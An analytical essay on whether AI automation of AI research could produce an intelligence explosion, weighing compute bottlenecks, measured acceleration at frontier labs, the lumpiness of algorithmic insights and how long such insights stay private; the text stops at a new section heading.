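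The five researchers disagreed most about how much more AI could learn from experiments on the same chips. Their estimates of the gain ranged from 5% to fivefold for eliminating bugs in experiments, and from 5% to tenfold for running experiments at a smaller scale wherever possible. One researcher thought that people already choose experiments about as well as the noise in the results allows. Another suspected that a few experiments produce most of the value, so better judgment about which to run could matter a great deal. They also noted that the time needed to write code usually limits small experiments, and AI could remove that limit. But some methods don't work at small scale. For example, training on people's ratings of a model's answers may do nothing for GPT-2 even though it works well for GPT-4.

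This sample is small, drawn from the interviewers' own networks, and nearly three years old, but more recent evidence supports the same conclusion. Naam's figures for OpenAI show 124 times more tokens per researcher but only 1.6 times more experiments, as we would expect if chips limited the number of experiments.

### Slower researchers would slow a laboratory

Chan and colleagues suggest considering the reverse case. If there were a tenth as many AI researchers today, or if they worked a tenth as fast, progress would probably slow dramatically. It would be a strange coincidence if labor mattered this much below its current level but stopped mattering just above it. The same argument applies to the quality of researchers. A laboratory that employed only mediocre researchers would waste many of its experiments, and researchers better than any living person would presumably waste fewer than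 the best people do now.

This is a good reply to anyone who thinks extra labor would achieve almost nothing, but it doesn't rule out a ceiling. When σ is 0.5, cutting a laboratory's labor to a tenth makes its useful research effort 5.5 times smaller, while raising labor tenfold at the same laboratory makes it only 1.8 times larger. It also wouldn't be surprising for a laboratory to be near the point where extra labor starts to help less, because companies choose how to divide their money between staff and chips, and they have no reason to buy much more of one than they can use with the other.

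### Better algorithms found with more chips

Compute has held AI back before. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?*, a history of AI's inputs, traces many of the field's basic ideas to the 1950s and 1960s, when nobody had the resources to carry them out.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that algorithmic progress has dominated the growth in AI capabilities in recent years. He disclosed that Anthropic had trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations, less than outsiders had typically estimated. But he also called compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

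These statements are compatible because a laboratory uses chips both to train its final models and to find the algorithms that improve them. Kaplan's disclosure is good evidence that capability can rise a long way without enormous training runs. It doesn't show how much capability would have risen if the supply of research chips had stopped growing, which hasn't happened. According to Josh You's *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*, a data analysis for Epoch AI, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure from July to September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Some of that presumably went to serving customers, so research compute may have grown more slowly or more quickly than the total.

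Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, argues that growth in research compute changes how we should read METR's finding that AI was responsible for perhaps 80% of Anthropic's recent acceleration. When AI makes researchers more productive, the company has a strong incentive to buy them more chips. In his model, progress is proportional to labor^0.55 × compute^0.45, so σ, the elasticity of substitution between labor and compute, is 1. Ten times more labor makes progress 3.5 times faster, but ten times more of both makes it ten times faster. Once he counts the extra research compute, AI's share of the acceleration falls below half. On this account, the acceleration would be weaker if the supply of chips stopped growing.

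Growth in training compute may also have inflated estimates of r, since methods like the transformer give larger gains in larger runs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, thinks the resulting error is small, because companies probably compare each set of algorithms with one only a few months older, and compute doesn't grow much in that time. He illustrates the correction with invented figures for a yearly comparison, in which a company's 2026 algorithms need 3.3 times less compute than its 2025 algorithms at 2026 scale, but only 2.5 times less at 2025 scale. Because r depends on the logarithm of the gain, using the smaller figure would lower r by about a quarter, for example from 1.2 to 0.9. More frequent comparisons would shrink the error, but most estimates of r are close enough to 1 that even a modest correction could matter.

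### Tasks that AI can't do

Besides chips, research could run short of people for any task that AI can't do, as in Davidson's simple calculation. One such task is probably deciding which goals to pursue. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that the company's Claude models could match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, but were much worse at choosing goals.

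Tadepalli also has a formula for this limit. If AI does a share α of research tasks and has unlimited compute, research capacity can be at most (1 − α)^(−1/(1−σ)) times what people could achieve alone. Here σ measures how well more work on one task makes up for less on another, and the formula applies when σ is below 1.

| Share of tasks that AI does | Ceiling if σ = 0 | Ceiling if σ = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
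| 50% | 2 times | 4 times |
| 90% | 10 times | 100 times |
| 99% | 100 times | 10,000 times |

The ceiling rises as AI learns more tasks. If AI took over half of the remaining human tasks every year, the ceiling would double each year with a σ of 0 and quadruple with a σ of 0.5. Research could therefore speed up a great deal even while people remained essential.

Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek reached a related result in their 2026 model of AI-driven growth, which covers both hardware and software. Chan and colleagues report that, in this model, automation could in principle cause an explosion despite these bottlenecks if it spread quickly enough through research in both areas. Hard tasks therefore needn't prevent an explosion, but they still might. There is no good data on which tasks will stay difficult or how much they would slow research down.

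### Work that has to happen in order

Some delays would remain even if chips were plentiful and no task needed a human. Suppose a project needs ten week-long experiments, and researchers can't design each one until they have seen the result of the one before. The project takes ten weeks whether it has a hundred researchers or a hundred million. Extra chips help only if they make each experiment finish sooner. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions a common delay of this kind, the long time researchers need to learn whether a change to an algorithm really improved a model.

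Trammell's limits on parallel work, such as the rounds of changes and tests that a factory's engineers need, are partly of this kind. We can't work out from them how fast research could go before it reached them. Researchers who could choose among many possible experiments might learn as much from a sequence of three as from ten.

Training runs of three months or more are probably the most important delay. If each model had to finish training before the next could start, a developer could train only about four generations a year. Better algorithms can shorten the runs. If training efficiency keeps doubling every 4.5 months, as it has recently, a model that takes three months to train now would take about two weeks on the same chips a year from now. But using all of that gain to shorten training would leave none for making the model more capable, so a developer that wants both has to split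 it.

Training time is a better argument against a takeoff lasting days or weeks than against one lasting a year or two, because developers can also keep improving a model they have already trained.

### Data

Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress after 2028. People may also struggle to write useful training examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and coding, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting a model make many attempts and learn from the ones that pass an automatic check. A similar method could work for AI research, because agents can change some training code and measure the result.

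Better selection can also get more out of the existing supply. In *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, Patel and Han (2026) trained small models with every combination of methods and public text collections from different years. Between 2019 and 2025, better data cut the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12, and better model designs by a factor of 3.7. Their largest runs used 10¹⁹ operations, millions of times fewer than outside estimates for GPT-4. So researchers can find some valuable improvements with very few chips, although the tests were fairly easy and the result might not hold for the largest models.

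Data is a much harder limit when it has to come from the physical world. One researcher Forethought interviewed gave robotics as an example, and said that abundant AI labor might be most useful for building laboratories that return results faster. A shortage of such data would do little to stop AI from getting better at AI research, but it could leave the resulting systems weak at biology or robotics for some time.

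### Measurements that would help

The most useful missing figure is how much compute each company used each year for research experiments, separate from training and serving customers. Whitfill and Wu could then replace their assumed ratio of one-third and check whether companies have been running more frontier-sized experiments. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute. A series of such snapshots from several companies could show how the allocation responds to prices, which a single snapshot can't.

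Companies could also publish how often a method that does better in small experiments still does better in large ones, and how large the small experiments must be for their results to hold at large scale. If a thousandth of frontier scale is usually enough, and the required fraction is falling, chips limit the pace less than the estimate near zero suggests. Davidson asks for a related test, in which a company uses its newest algorithms to train a model at the previous year's scale and reports how much of their advantage remains.

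An experiment would be more convincing than any of these records, because companies change their staff, chips and methods together. Whitfill and Wu plan randomized trials to measure σ directly. A laboratory could also extend Trammell's proposed test of increasingly large groups of agents by varying the number of chips independently. If adding agents soon stopped helping with a fixed number of chips, but helped again when the team got more chips, that would be strong evidence of a compute bottleneck. If more chips made no difference either, the cause would more likely be duplicated work or steps that have to happen in order.

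Some of the relevant evidence isn't public. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. Even with access to that evidence, METR and Anthropic's researchers remained very uncertain, because much of it had several plausible interpretations.

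## How much AI research is already automated

Some published figures on AI's role in AI research measure the share of the work that AI does. Others measure how much more each researcher gets done or how much faster AI improves.

Suppose each of a researcher's projects takes 20 hours of coding and 20 hours of other work, such as choosing experiments and interpreting results. If AI does all the coding instantly and for free, it has automated half the job. Each project now takes 20 hours, so the researcher finishes two in the time one used to take. Better coding AI can't make the researcher any faster while the other work still takes 20 hours. AI progress would less than double, because the projects also need chips. In Tadepalli's formula for labor and compute, doubling the labor without adding chips makes progress 46% faster.

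### The share of the work

The best-known figure is for code. Anthropic reported that its Claude models wrote more than 80% of the code merged into its codebase in May 2026, up from the low single digits in January 2025, before it released its coding agent, Claude Code. The company counted the lines merged into production that it could attribute to Claude. It considers the figure conservative because its tracking has gaps and other software automatically generated some of the remaining lines. Its executives have estimated 90% or more, but that estimate also covers scripts and experimental code.

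Lines of code are a poor measure of work. An engineer might spend a morning working out which ten lines to change, while Claude writes a thousand lines of routine tests in minutes.

A broader figure is the share of research and development work that AI completed by itself, with people supervising only at a high level. Chan and colleagues, citing Anthropic, report that it rose from 1% in March 2026 to 26% in August. They don't say how Anthropic weighted the tasks, which could change the figure a lot. If AI completes nine one-hour tasks while a person does one 40-hour task, AI has done 90% of the tasks but only 18% of the work measured in hours.

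Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the writer Benjamin Todd's extrapolation of Anthropic's data, in which Claude leads the company's research by mid-2027 and may do nearly all of it by the end of that year. Automation could easily take longer than this, because people have presumably handed over the easiest work first.

*Research acceleration* (2026), the September OpenAI report that is the source of the figure of 3.1 agent workdays per human workday, sorts the work of the company's agents into six phases: deciding what to work on, designing, building, running, analyzing and communicating. Agents did more of every kind of work in August than in January, with notable growth in technical help and in monitoring training runs. High-level planning was still a tiny fraction of the total. Researchers also posted fewer requests for technical support,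 and one team stopped holding help sessions.

OpenAI said it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", which carries out well-defined tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. But its results were still very uneven in November. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the process of running a trained model.

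### Longer tasks and better judgment

METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI model completes half the time. It measures what AI can do, not how much people use it. The horizon was about four minutes for Claude Opus 3 in March 2024, an hour and a half for Claude Sonnet 3.7 a year later, and 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 a year after that. It doubled three times in the second year, or once every four months, compared with once every seven months in the earlier trend.

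METR then began to run out of long tasks. In January 2026, it had expanded its set of tasks lasting eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*. Even so, it could say only that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic released in April, had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

A model that fails half the time needs somebody to check its work, so METR also publishes the task length at which a model succeeds 80% of the time, which is always much shorter than the 50% length. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) gives it as 1 hour and 10 minutes for the best model at the time.

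Most of METR's tasks are in software engineering, with clear criteria for success. In Anthropic's own tests, AI has done well on research with similarly clear criteria. Anthropic regularly asks its models to make a small training program run faster. A skilled person takes four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. Claude Opus 4 averaged threefold in May 2025, and Mythos Preview averaged 52-fold by April 2026. In another test, agents worked on getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the weak model's performance and the strong model's best, while two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people chose the problem and the scoring method, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-sized models.

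How well AI chooses what to do next is harder to test. Anthropic found 129 moments when one of its researchers had taken a wrong turn, showed Claude the work up to that point, and asked it for the next step. A second copy of Claude, which could see how the session ended, then compared the model's suggestion with the researcher's choice. It rated the suggestion better 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. On another 127 moments when the researcher had chosen well, it rated the model's suggestion better only about 20% of the time. AI with this record could give a useful second opinion but would be a poor replacement for a good researcher.

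### How much more researchers get done

Anthropic's engineers merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thought the true figure was somewhat lower.

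Some of the extra output is work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that a person would have needed four years to do the same. But Anthropic would probably never have assigned an engineer to this for four years, so the fixes didn't save that much of an engineer's time.

People's own estimates are also unreliable. In METR's trial of early-2025 tools, experienced open-source developers thought AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower. Those tools are long out of date, and METR's *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (2026) explains that a follow-up gave unreliable results. By then many developers no longer wanted to work without AI, which made a fair comparison difficult.

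METR also surveyed people in 2026 about both the speed and the value of their work. The median respondent reported working three times faster but producing only 1.4 to 2 times as much value. METR's own staff gave the lowest estimates of any group, perhaps because they knew about the earlier trial.

Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, tried to work out what eight times more code implies without relying on anyone's impressions (Kwa, 2026). He assumed that coding took half of a researcher's time before AI. If the other half were a strict bottleneck, useful code output could at most double, as in the example above. An eightfold rise therefore means either that more code can partly make up for less of the other work, or that much of the new code has little value.

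In the simplest version of Kwa's model, research output rises with the square root of code output, which gives a gain of 2.8 times. The gain is 2.3 to 2.7 times if AI helps less with important code than with routine code. It falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 times if AI also uses 1.83 times as many lines for the same task, a rough figure from METR's trial. Kwa's central estimate is about 2.5 times, though others at METR disagree.

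The table puts several of these figures into Tadepalli's formula.

| Evidence, taken at face value | Researchers' output | AI progress on the same chips |
|---|---|---|
| METR's survey, low end | 1.4 times | 1.2 times |
| METR's survey, high end | 2 times | 1.5 times |
| Kwa's central estimate | 2.5 times | 1.7 times |
| Anthropic's staff poll | 4 times | 2.1 times |
| Code merged per engineer | 8 times | 3.1 times |

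How much a gain in productivity speeds up progress is itself uncertain. Anthropic once estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly ten times the uplift it observed. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* interprets this as a productivity gain of about 40x, and guesses that 5x would be enough. The formula gives 3.5x. Anthropic's figure is hard to accept, because it would mean that making the workforce 40 times as productive only doubled the pace.

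### How far this is from an explosion

A research speedup, even a large one, leads to an explosion only if it keeps growing. With an exhaustion exponent (β) of 0.5, for example, AI would have to make research 41% faster every time software efficiency doubled just to keep progress from slowing, and an explosion would require a larger increase per doubling.

In METR's July 2026 paper on the economics of recursive self-improvement, Tom Cunningham and eight co-authors estimated how close AI research was to this point. According to Chan and colleagues' summary, productivity gains had not reached the level needed for an explosion, but gains from newer systems were probably approaching it. This is more worrying than Naam's estimate two months later that the loop was five to ten times too weak. Both estimates are very rough and came before METR's close look at Anthropic in the autumn.

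### Whether AI is improving faster

If automation is speeding up AI research a lot, AI's capabilities should eventually improve faster. Epoch AI found that the best score on its Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, rose almost twice as fast in the two years after about April 2024 as in the two years before. Growth in METR's time horizon also sped up, by 40% in October 2024. But these changes coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and heavier use of reinforcement learning, and AI wrote little of the laboratories' code at the time. They are therefore poor evidence that AI was speeding up its own development.

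In September 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best score had risen about 14 points a year since September 2024. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November, five points above the previous best and above the trend. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it about a week later. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 154 a year earlier, so the gain over the year was about 20 points, or 1.4 times the trend. This suggests a second acceleration, though the comparison is rough because one model's score can be off by a few points.

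METR's assessment of Anthropic gives a larger figure. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data. They used Anthropic's own version of the index, which also covers unreleased models. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that Anthropic's models have improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. An analysis that included models from all developers gave 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than other developers do.

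These estimates are sensitive to the assumed start date of the acceleration because it is so recent. *Over Eight Months of Progress in Two* reports an earlier calculation by Anthropic in which progress went from 15.5 points a year to 28.8 if the change began with Claude Opus 4.5. If it began with Opus 4.6, released less than three months later, progress went from 15.7 to 67.4. The 67.4 figure depends heavily on the jump to Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd thought an unusually large increase in training compute might explain that jump. Lorica (2026) reports in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR has since examined Anthropic's records and is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the acceleration.

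If METR is right that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration, AI made Anthropic's progress about 1.7 times faster, which matches Kwa's central estimate in the table. If Tadepalli is right that AI caused less than half of the acceleration once we count the extra research compute, AI made progress less than 1.5 times faster. Either effect is substantial, given that AI wrote almost none of the company's code at the start of 2025.

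It is less clear how widely the acceleration applies. METR's estimate covers only well-specified tasks. Epoch AI found acceleration in three of four measures of capability, mostly in programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answers and developers have concentrated their training. The fourth measure, which gives models only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, showed no acceleration, but it had little early data and could have missed a real change.

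### Companies measuring themselves

Anthropic's safety policy sets its threshold for "dramatic" acceleration at twice the fastest sustained rate of progress from before AI contributed much, with AI as a plausible cause. In August 2026 the company said publicly that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the company's central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version.

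The public statement was accurate as a central estimate but greatly understated the uncertainty. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed its early-warning threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argues from METR's later findings that Anthropic has now crossed the threshold for dramatic acceleration. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but had no part in the assessment.

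METR had also criticized Anthropic's February risk report for relying on a staff survey, which METR thought provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its size and the way Anthropic framed the questions. OpenAI and Anthropic also use AI to grade AI. OpenAI had an agent classify which research tasks had succeeded, and Anthropic had Claude judge its own coding sessions. By Claude's judgment, the success rate on Anthropic's most open-ended tasks reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months. The rise is probably real, since staff also corrected Claude less often, but the 76% could be too high if Claude grades leniently.

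Chan, Padarath and colleagues propose 14 indicators of AI research automation that companies and outsiders could track, because existing benchmarks mostly test software engineering and may not reflect real work. Companies could record how they divide their computing power, how much they spend on computing relative to staff, and how often AI makes high-stakes decisions. They could also run randomized comparisons of people and AI, and check afterward how many AI errors their reviewers missed. Outsiders could estimate some figures, such as the number of researchers, from public sources. The indicators would be useful even if no law required companies to report them.

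How researchers spend their time is one of the simplest signs of whether better coding AI would still speed up research. In Kwa's model, researchers spend half their time coding before AI, and after an eightfold rise in code they could spend 17%, 50% or 83%. A share of 17% would mean that other work was holding them back, so making AI better at coding would add little. If the share were 83%, code would be replacing much of that other work, and better coding AI could still speed up research a great deal.

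## Whether progress comes from a few large insights

How far one laboratory can get ahead of the others depends partly on whether progress comes from a few large insights or many small ones. Hanson calls this the "lumpiness" of progress, and he and Yudkowsky disagreed about it in their 2008 debate.

### Why Hanson expects small steps

Hanson thought the AI revolution would resemble the Agricultural and Industrial Revolutions. *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* summarizes this as a process in which many people improve many technologies over decades or centuries, and each invention helps with the next, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railroads.

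Hanson gave a more general argument on his blog Overcoming Bias in March 2018. Research on innovation finds that most of the value of innovation usually comes from many small advances, and he thought computer science had followed the same pattern. He accepted exceptions such as nuclear weapons and the origin of humans. But he argued that without a specific reason to think AI is one of them, we should expect it to develop like most other technologies.

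Large ideas also tend to need small ones before they are much use. Hanson gives the example of locomotives in AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (2019). On a chart of the best locomotive at each date, the biggest jumps in speed or energy efficiency make up only a small part of the total improvement. If an insight takes years of further work to exploit, other teams can join in during that time.

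Older software offers some evidence that progress comes mostly from small improvements. A 2013 review by Katja Grace, which *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) quotes, covered several decades of progress in areas including chess, Go and physics simulation. It found that better algorithms had contributed roughly 50–100% as much as better hardware. The improvements were mostly incremental and formed a fairly smooth curve, though the data were often noisy.

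Yudkowsky's counterexample was AlphaGo Zero, a 2017 DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. It used none of the strategy people had built up over centuries, and it played better than the programs that did. Hanson replied that one large earthquake shouldn't much change anyone's estimate of how common large earthquakes are, though two in a row would be stronger evidence. That reply is reasonable for a program that plays one game, but the transformer, which also dates from 2017, changed almost the whole field.

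Small insights can also add up to a sudden jump. One of Hanson's readers pointed out that many of the improvements behind the first nuclear bomb added nothing to its yield by themselves, but together they raised it from zero to 22 kilotons of TNT. *Lumpiness*, a page on Issa Rice's wiki, makes the same point about AI. So Hanson's argument doesn't rule out a sudden takeoff. It better supports the claim that rivals would be close behind, since a team only a few small insights short of a threshold will probably cross it soon.

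### The citation test

Hanson proposed a test that doesn't depend on choosing examples. Larger advances should attract more citations, so if AI research is unusually lumpy, a few papers should collect an unusually large share of the field's citations.

For comparison, he used a finding that goes back to Radicchi, Fortunato and Castellano (2008), in *Universality of citation distributions*. They divided each paper's citations by the average for its field and year. After this adjustment, 14 fields as different as nuclear physics and tropical medicine followed nearly the same lognormal distribution, which means that the logarithm of the adjusted count follows a bell curve. The variance of that bell curve was 1.3 both for all the fields together and for cybernetics, the one computer science category. Among papers cited at least once, this implies that the top 1% get about 12% of the citations,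 the top 10% get 44%, and the bottom half get 13%.

Hanson considers the distribution of citations "not that lumpy", because the most-cited papers account for a fairly small share of them. But a tenth of the papers get nearly half the citations, which is still quite uneven, and Rice's wiki raises the question of why ordinary lumpiness wouldn't be enough for one team to leap ahead.

Fields also differ more than Hanson assumed. *Universality of citation distributions revisited* (Waltman, van Eck and van Raan, 2011) covered 184 fields. If citations followed the same curve in every field, about 10% of each field's papers would be in the top tenth overall. The actual share ranged from 7% in crystallography to 14% in the study of paper and wood. It was below 9% or above 11% in 55 fields, compared with about 13 expected by chance. Many fields were still fairly similar, especially when uncited papers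 were left out.

*Stronger artificial intelligence breakthroughs hasten their own exhaustion* (Lu, Bao and colleagues, 2026) is the closest thing to an up-to-date version of Hanson's test. They measured how unequally citations were distributed among computer science papers each year, using the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every paper gets the same number and close to 1 if one paper gets nearly all of them. The coefficient stayed near 0.60 until 2017, rose to a peak of 0.69, then fell slightly. If citations followed a lognormal curve throughout, the share going to the top 1% of papers would have risen from about 13% to 19%.

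This is some evidence against Hanson, who expected recent machine learning to be about as lumpy as other fields. But Lu and colleagues attribute the change to crowding. A paper can collect more citations because more people work on its topic, even if the advance is no larger. AI's share of computer science papers rose from 40% to over 55% between 2017 and 2025, and more than half of all moves between subfields were into AI.

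The test has other weaknesses. Hanson acknowledged that citations might depend only on how a paper ranks within its field, in which case the curve would look the same however large the best advances were. Companies also keep many of their best methods secret, so citation counts don't include them. A better test would directly measure how much each advance improved AI.

### Taking the improvements apart

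One study estimated that between 2012 and 2023, better methods cut the compute needed to train a language model to a given level by a factor of 22,000. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) later tried to find out which methods were responsible, in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*.

The researchers started with a small modern transformer and swapped its components for older versions, one at a time. These included the method for tracking word order and the procedure for adjusting the model's parameters. For each swap, they measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same accuracy. Most of the newer components gave less than a twofold gain. All of them together, including the transformer design, gave a 7.9-fold gain over the LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. Multiplying the separate gains would give 21.7, so the improvements partly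 overlap. Even with generous allowances for things they didn't test, such as better data, the total was only about 76-fold.

The missing gains seem to come from scale. Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of many sizes and found that the transformer improves more with each increase in compute. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach an easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. They extrapolated this widening gap to the compute used for notable models in 2023.

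A change in how developers divide compute between model size and training data also matters more at large scale. In 2020, Jared Kaplan and others at OpenAI advised developers with more compute to spend most of it on making models larger. In 2022, DeepMind researchers found that training data should grow just as fast as the model. Their recipe is known as Chinchilla, after the model they trained with it. The two recipes give similar results for small models but different results for large ones.

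| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Number of doublings |
|---|---|---|
| From LSTM to transformer | 352-fold | 8.5 |
| Chinchilla recipe | 3.7-fold | 1.9 |
| Everything else they counted | 2.6-fold | 1.4 |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 11.7 |

Because the gains multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit by doublings. The transformer accounts for 72% of the doublings, and the transformer and Chinchilla together account for 88%. These gains are far lumpier than those in Hanson's locomotive example.

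It also shows how a smooth trend can hide a single large insight. If developers kept using the same modern transformer design and trained it with more compute every year, their methods would seem to improve by about 63% a year relative to the LSTM, even though nobody had invented anything new.

The exact figures are uncertain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out that the experiments were tiny, so the result depends on extrapolating across about five orders of magnitude. Researchers have also spent far more effort tuning large transformers than large LSTMs, which could exaggerate the gap. The two changes still account for most of the total even if the measured difference in scaling is off by 25% in either direction. But the earlier estimate of 22,000 is 6.5 times as large as this total, and many small improvements could account for the difference.

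Small improvements may also matter more than the table shows. Patel and Han argue that many changes to model design were valuable mainly because they made large training runs possible, for example by keeping them stable. A measure of efficiency mostly misses this benefit. Their argument fits Hanson's claim that a large idea needs many small ones to make it work.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests another possible reason why so much of the gain depends on scale: developers were already planning to use huge amounts of compute, so they found methods that work best with it. If they had expected a fixed supply of chips, they might have looked for different improvements and found a more even mix of gains that do and don't depend on scale.

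Gundlach and his colleagues looked only at training methods up to 2023 and left out reasoning models, which may be another large insight. They cite an estimate that the switch to reasoning was equivalent to using ten times more training compute. Epoch AI notes that AI has recently improved without much growth in training compute, and thinks better data explains this more easily than a few methods that depend on scale.

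If the benefits of large insights depend on scale, a small group would find it hard to gain from one. In a very small training run of 10¹⁶ operations, all the algorithmic progress since 2012 might improve efficiency only about 20-fold, so a team with few chips might not even recognize an insight as important as the transformer.

The transformer didn't give its inventors a lasting lead either. Researchers at Google published it in 2017, and OpenAI used it to build the GPT models. A company that made a similar discovery now would probably keep it secret, and its lead would depend largely on how long it could do that.

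### How long an insight stays private

We can get a rough idea from open-weight models, whose trained parameters anyone can download. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that the best open models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, up from about three months in October 2025. The four-month lag was equivalent to 8 points on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The lag is longer for some abilities, and Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* puts it at six to seven months for cyber tasks in October 2026.

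OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1-preview, in September 2024. Four months later the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* calls the first really capable open reasoning model, although R1 didn't fully catch up.

These lags don't measure exactly how long a secret lasts. They start when a company releases a model, and the company may have had the insight for many months by then. A follower may also match a model by training on its answers, without discovering how its developer built it. DistilBERT, for example, learned from Google's BERT model and kept 97% of its abilities for about 3% of the training compute. This works only if the leader lets other people use its model. On the other hand, the leader's closest rivals are usually other companies with closed models, and they may be only weeks behind.

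Companies have private methods that work. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They used each model's training compute and release date to predict its score on a broad test, then checked whether some companies consistently did better than predicted. Some developers were up to 61 times more efficient than others, mainly with smaller models. But compute explained 80–90% of the performance of the best models, so private methods had little effect on which companies led.

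Mertens and colleagues may have underestimated how much private methods contribute. They needed figures for training compute, and Kaplan has since disclosed that outsiders typically overestimated Anthropic's. If a model used less compute than Mertens and colleagues assumed, its methods explain more of its performance. Their data also end before most of the recent progress.

Secrecy is less useful if somebody else is about to have the same idea, as happened with the variational autoencoder, a network that learns to generate new examples resembling its training data. Training requires working out how a small change to each parameter would affect the result, which is difficult because the network makes random choices partway through its calculations. The solution is to draw a random number ε with mean 0 and spread 1 and calculate z = μ + σε, rather than drawing z directly with mean μ and spread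 σ. This keeps the randomness separate from μ and σ, so the effect of changing either is easy to work out.

Kingma and Welling, at the University of Amsterdam, published this method in *Auto-Encoding Variational Bayes* in December 2013. Danilo Rezende and colleagues at Google DeepMind published the same idea in January 2014. Course notes from the University of Washington list both teams' names for it, the "re-parameterization trick" and "stochastic backpropagation". Members of the two teams then wrote *Semi-supervised Learning with Deep Generative Models* together. If either team had kept the method secret, it would have gained about a month. We can't infer from one well-known coincidence how often this happens, but it shows that an important insight needn't depend on a single group.

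### What a counterexample would look like

The evidence suggests that AI progress includes some very large insights, but that they haven't given any one group a lasting lead. As Hanson argues in *What are reasonable AI fears* (2023), very large single advances, advances that improve abilities broadly, and powerful technologies that one project keeps secret for a long time are each rare, and the combination is rarer still. AlphaGo Zero was a large advance, but only in Go. The transformer was both large and broad, but Google published it.

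For a counterexample, one laboratory's models would have to be far better than anyone else's at many kinds of task, and rivals with just as much compute would have to try and fail to match them for a year or more. On Epoch AI's index, that might be a lead of about 14 points, which is a year of progress at the recent trend, lasting through several rounds of new models. Without the condition on compute, the leader might simply have more chips.

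GPT-4 is probably the closest example so far of a large insight putting one lab well ahead. OpenAI released it in March 2023, and open models took more than a year to match it. But its training run was also very large for the time, which could explain much of the delay. Anthropic had a better model by March 2024.

During a takeoff, a much shorter lead could be enough. If an insight made one laboratory's research ten times faster and its rivals took four months to copy it, the laboratory would make as much progress in those four months as it used to make in over three years. It might also keep its best models for its own research. Outsiders would then have no released model to compare with their own, so they couldn't estimate the lead from the lag between open and closed models.

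## Whether progress depends on particular researchers

Rival laboratories have usually copied large insights in AI quickly, but somebody had to have each insight first. If the same few people keep having them, the field could slow down a lot without those people. How much it would slow depends on how unevenly researchers contribute and how replaceable they are, meaning how much of a person's contribution others would supply, and how soon, if that person stopped. States that have attacked nuclear scientists or restricted researchers' travel seem to assume that such people are hard to replace.

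### Judgment and private knowledge

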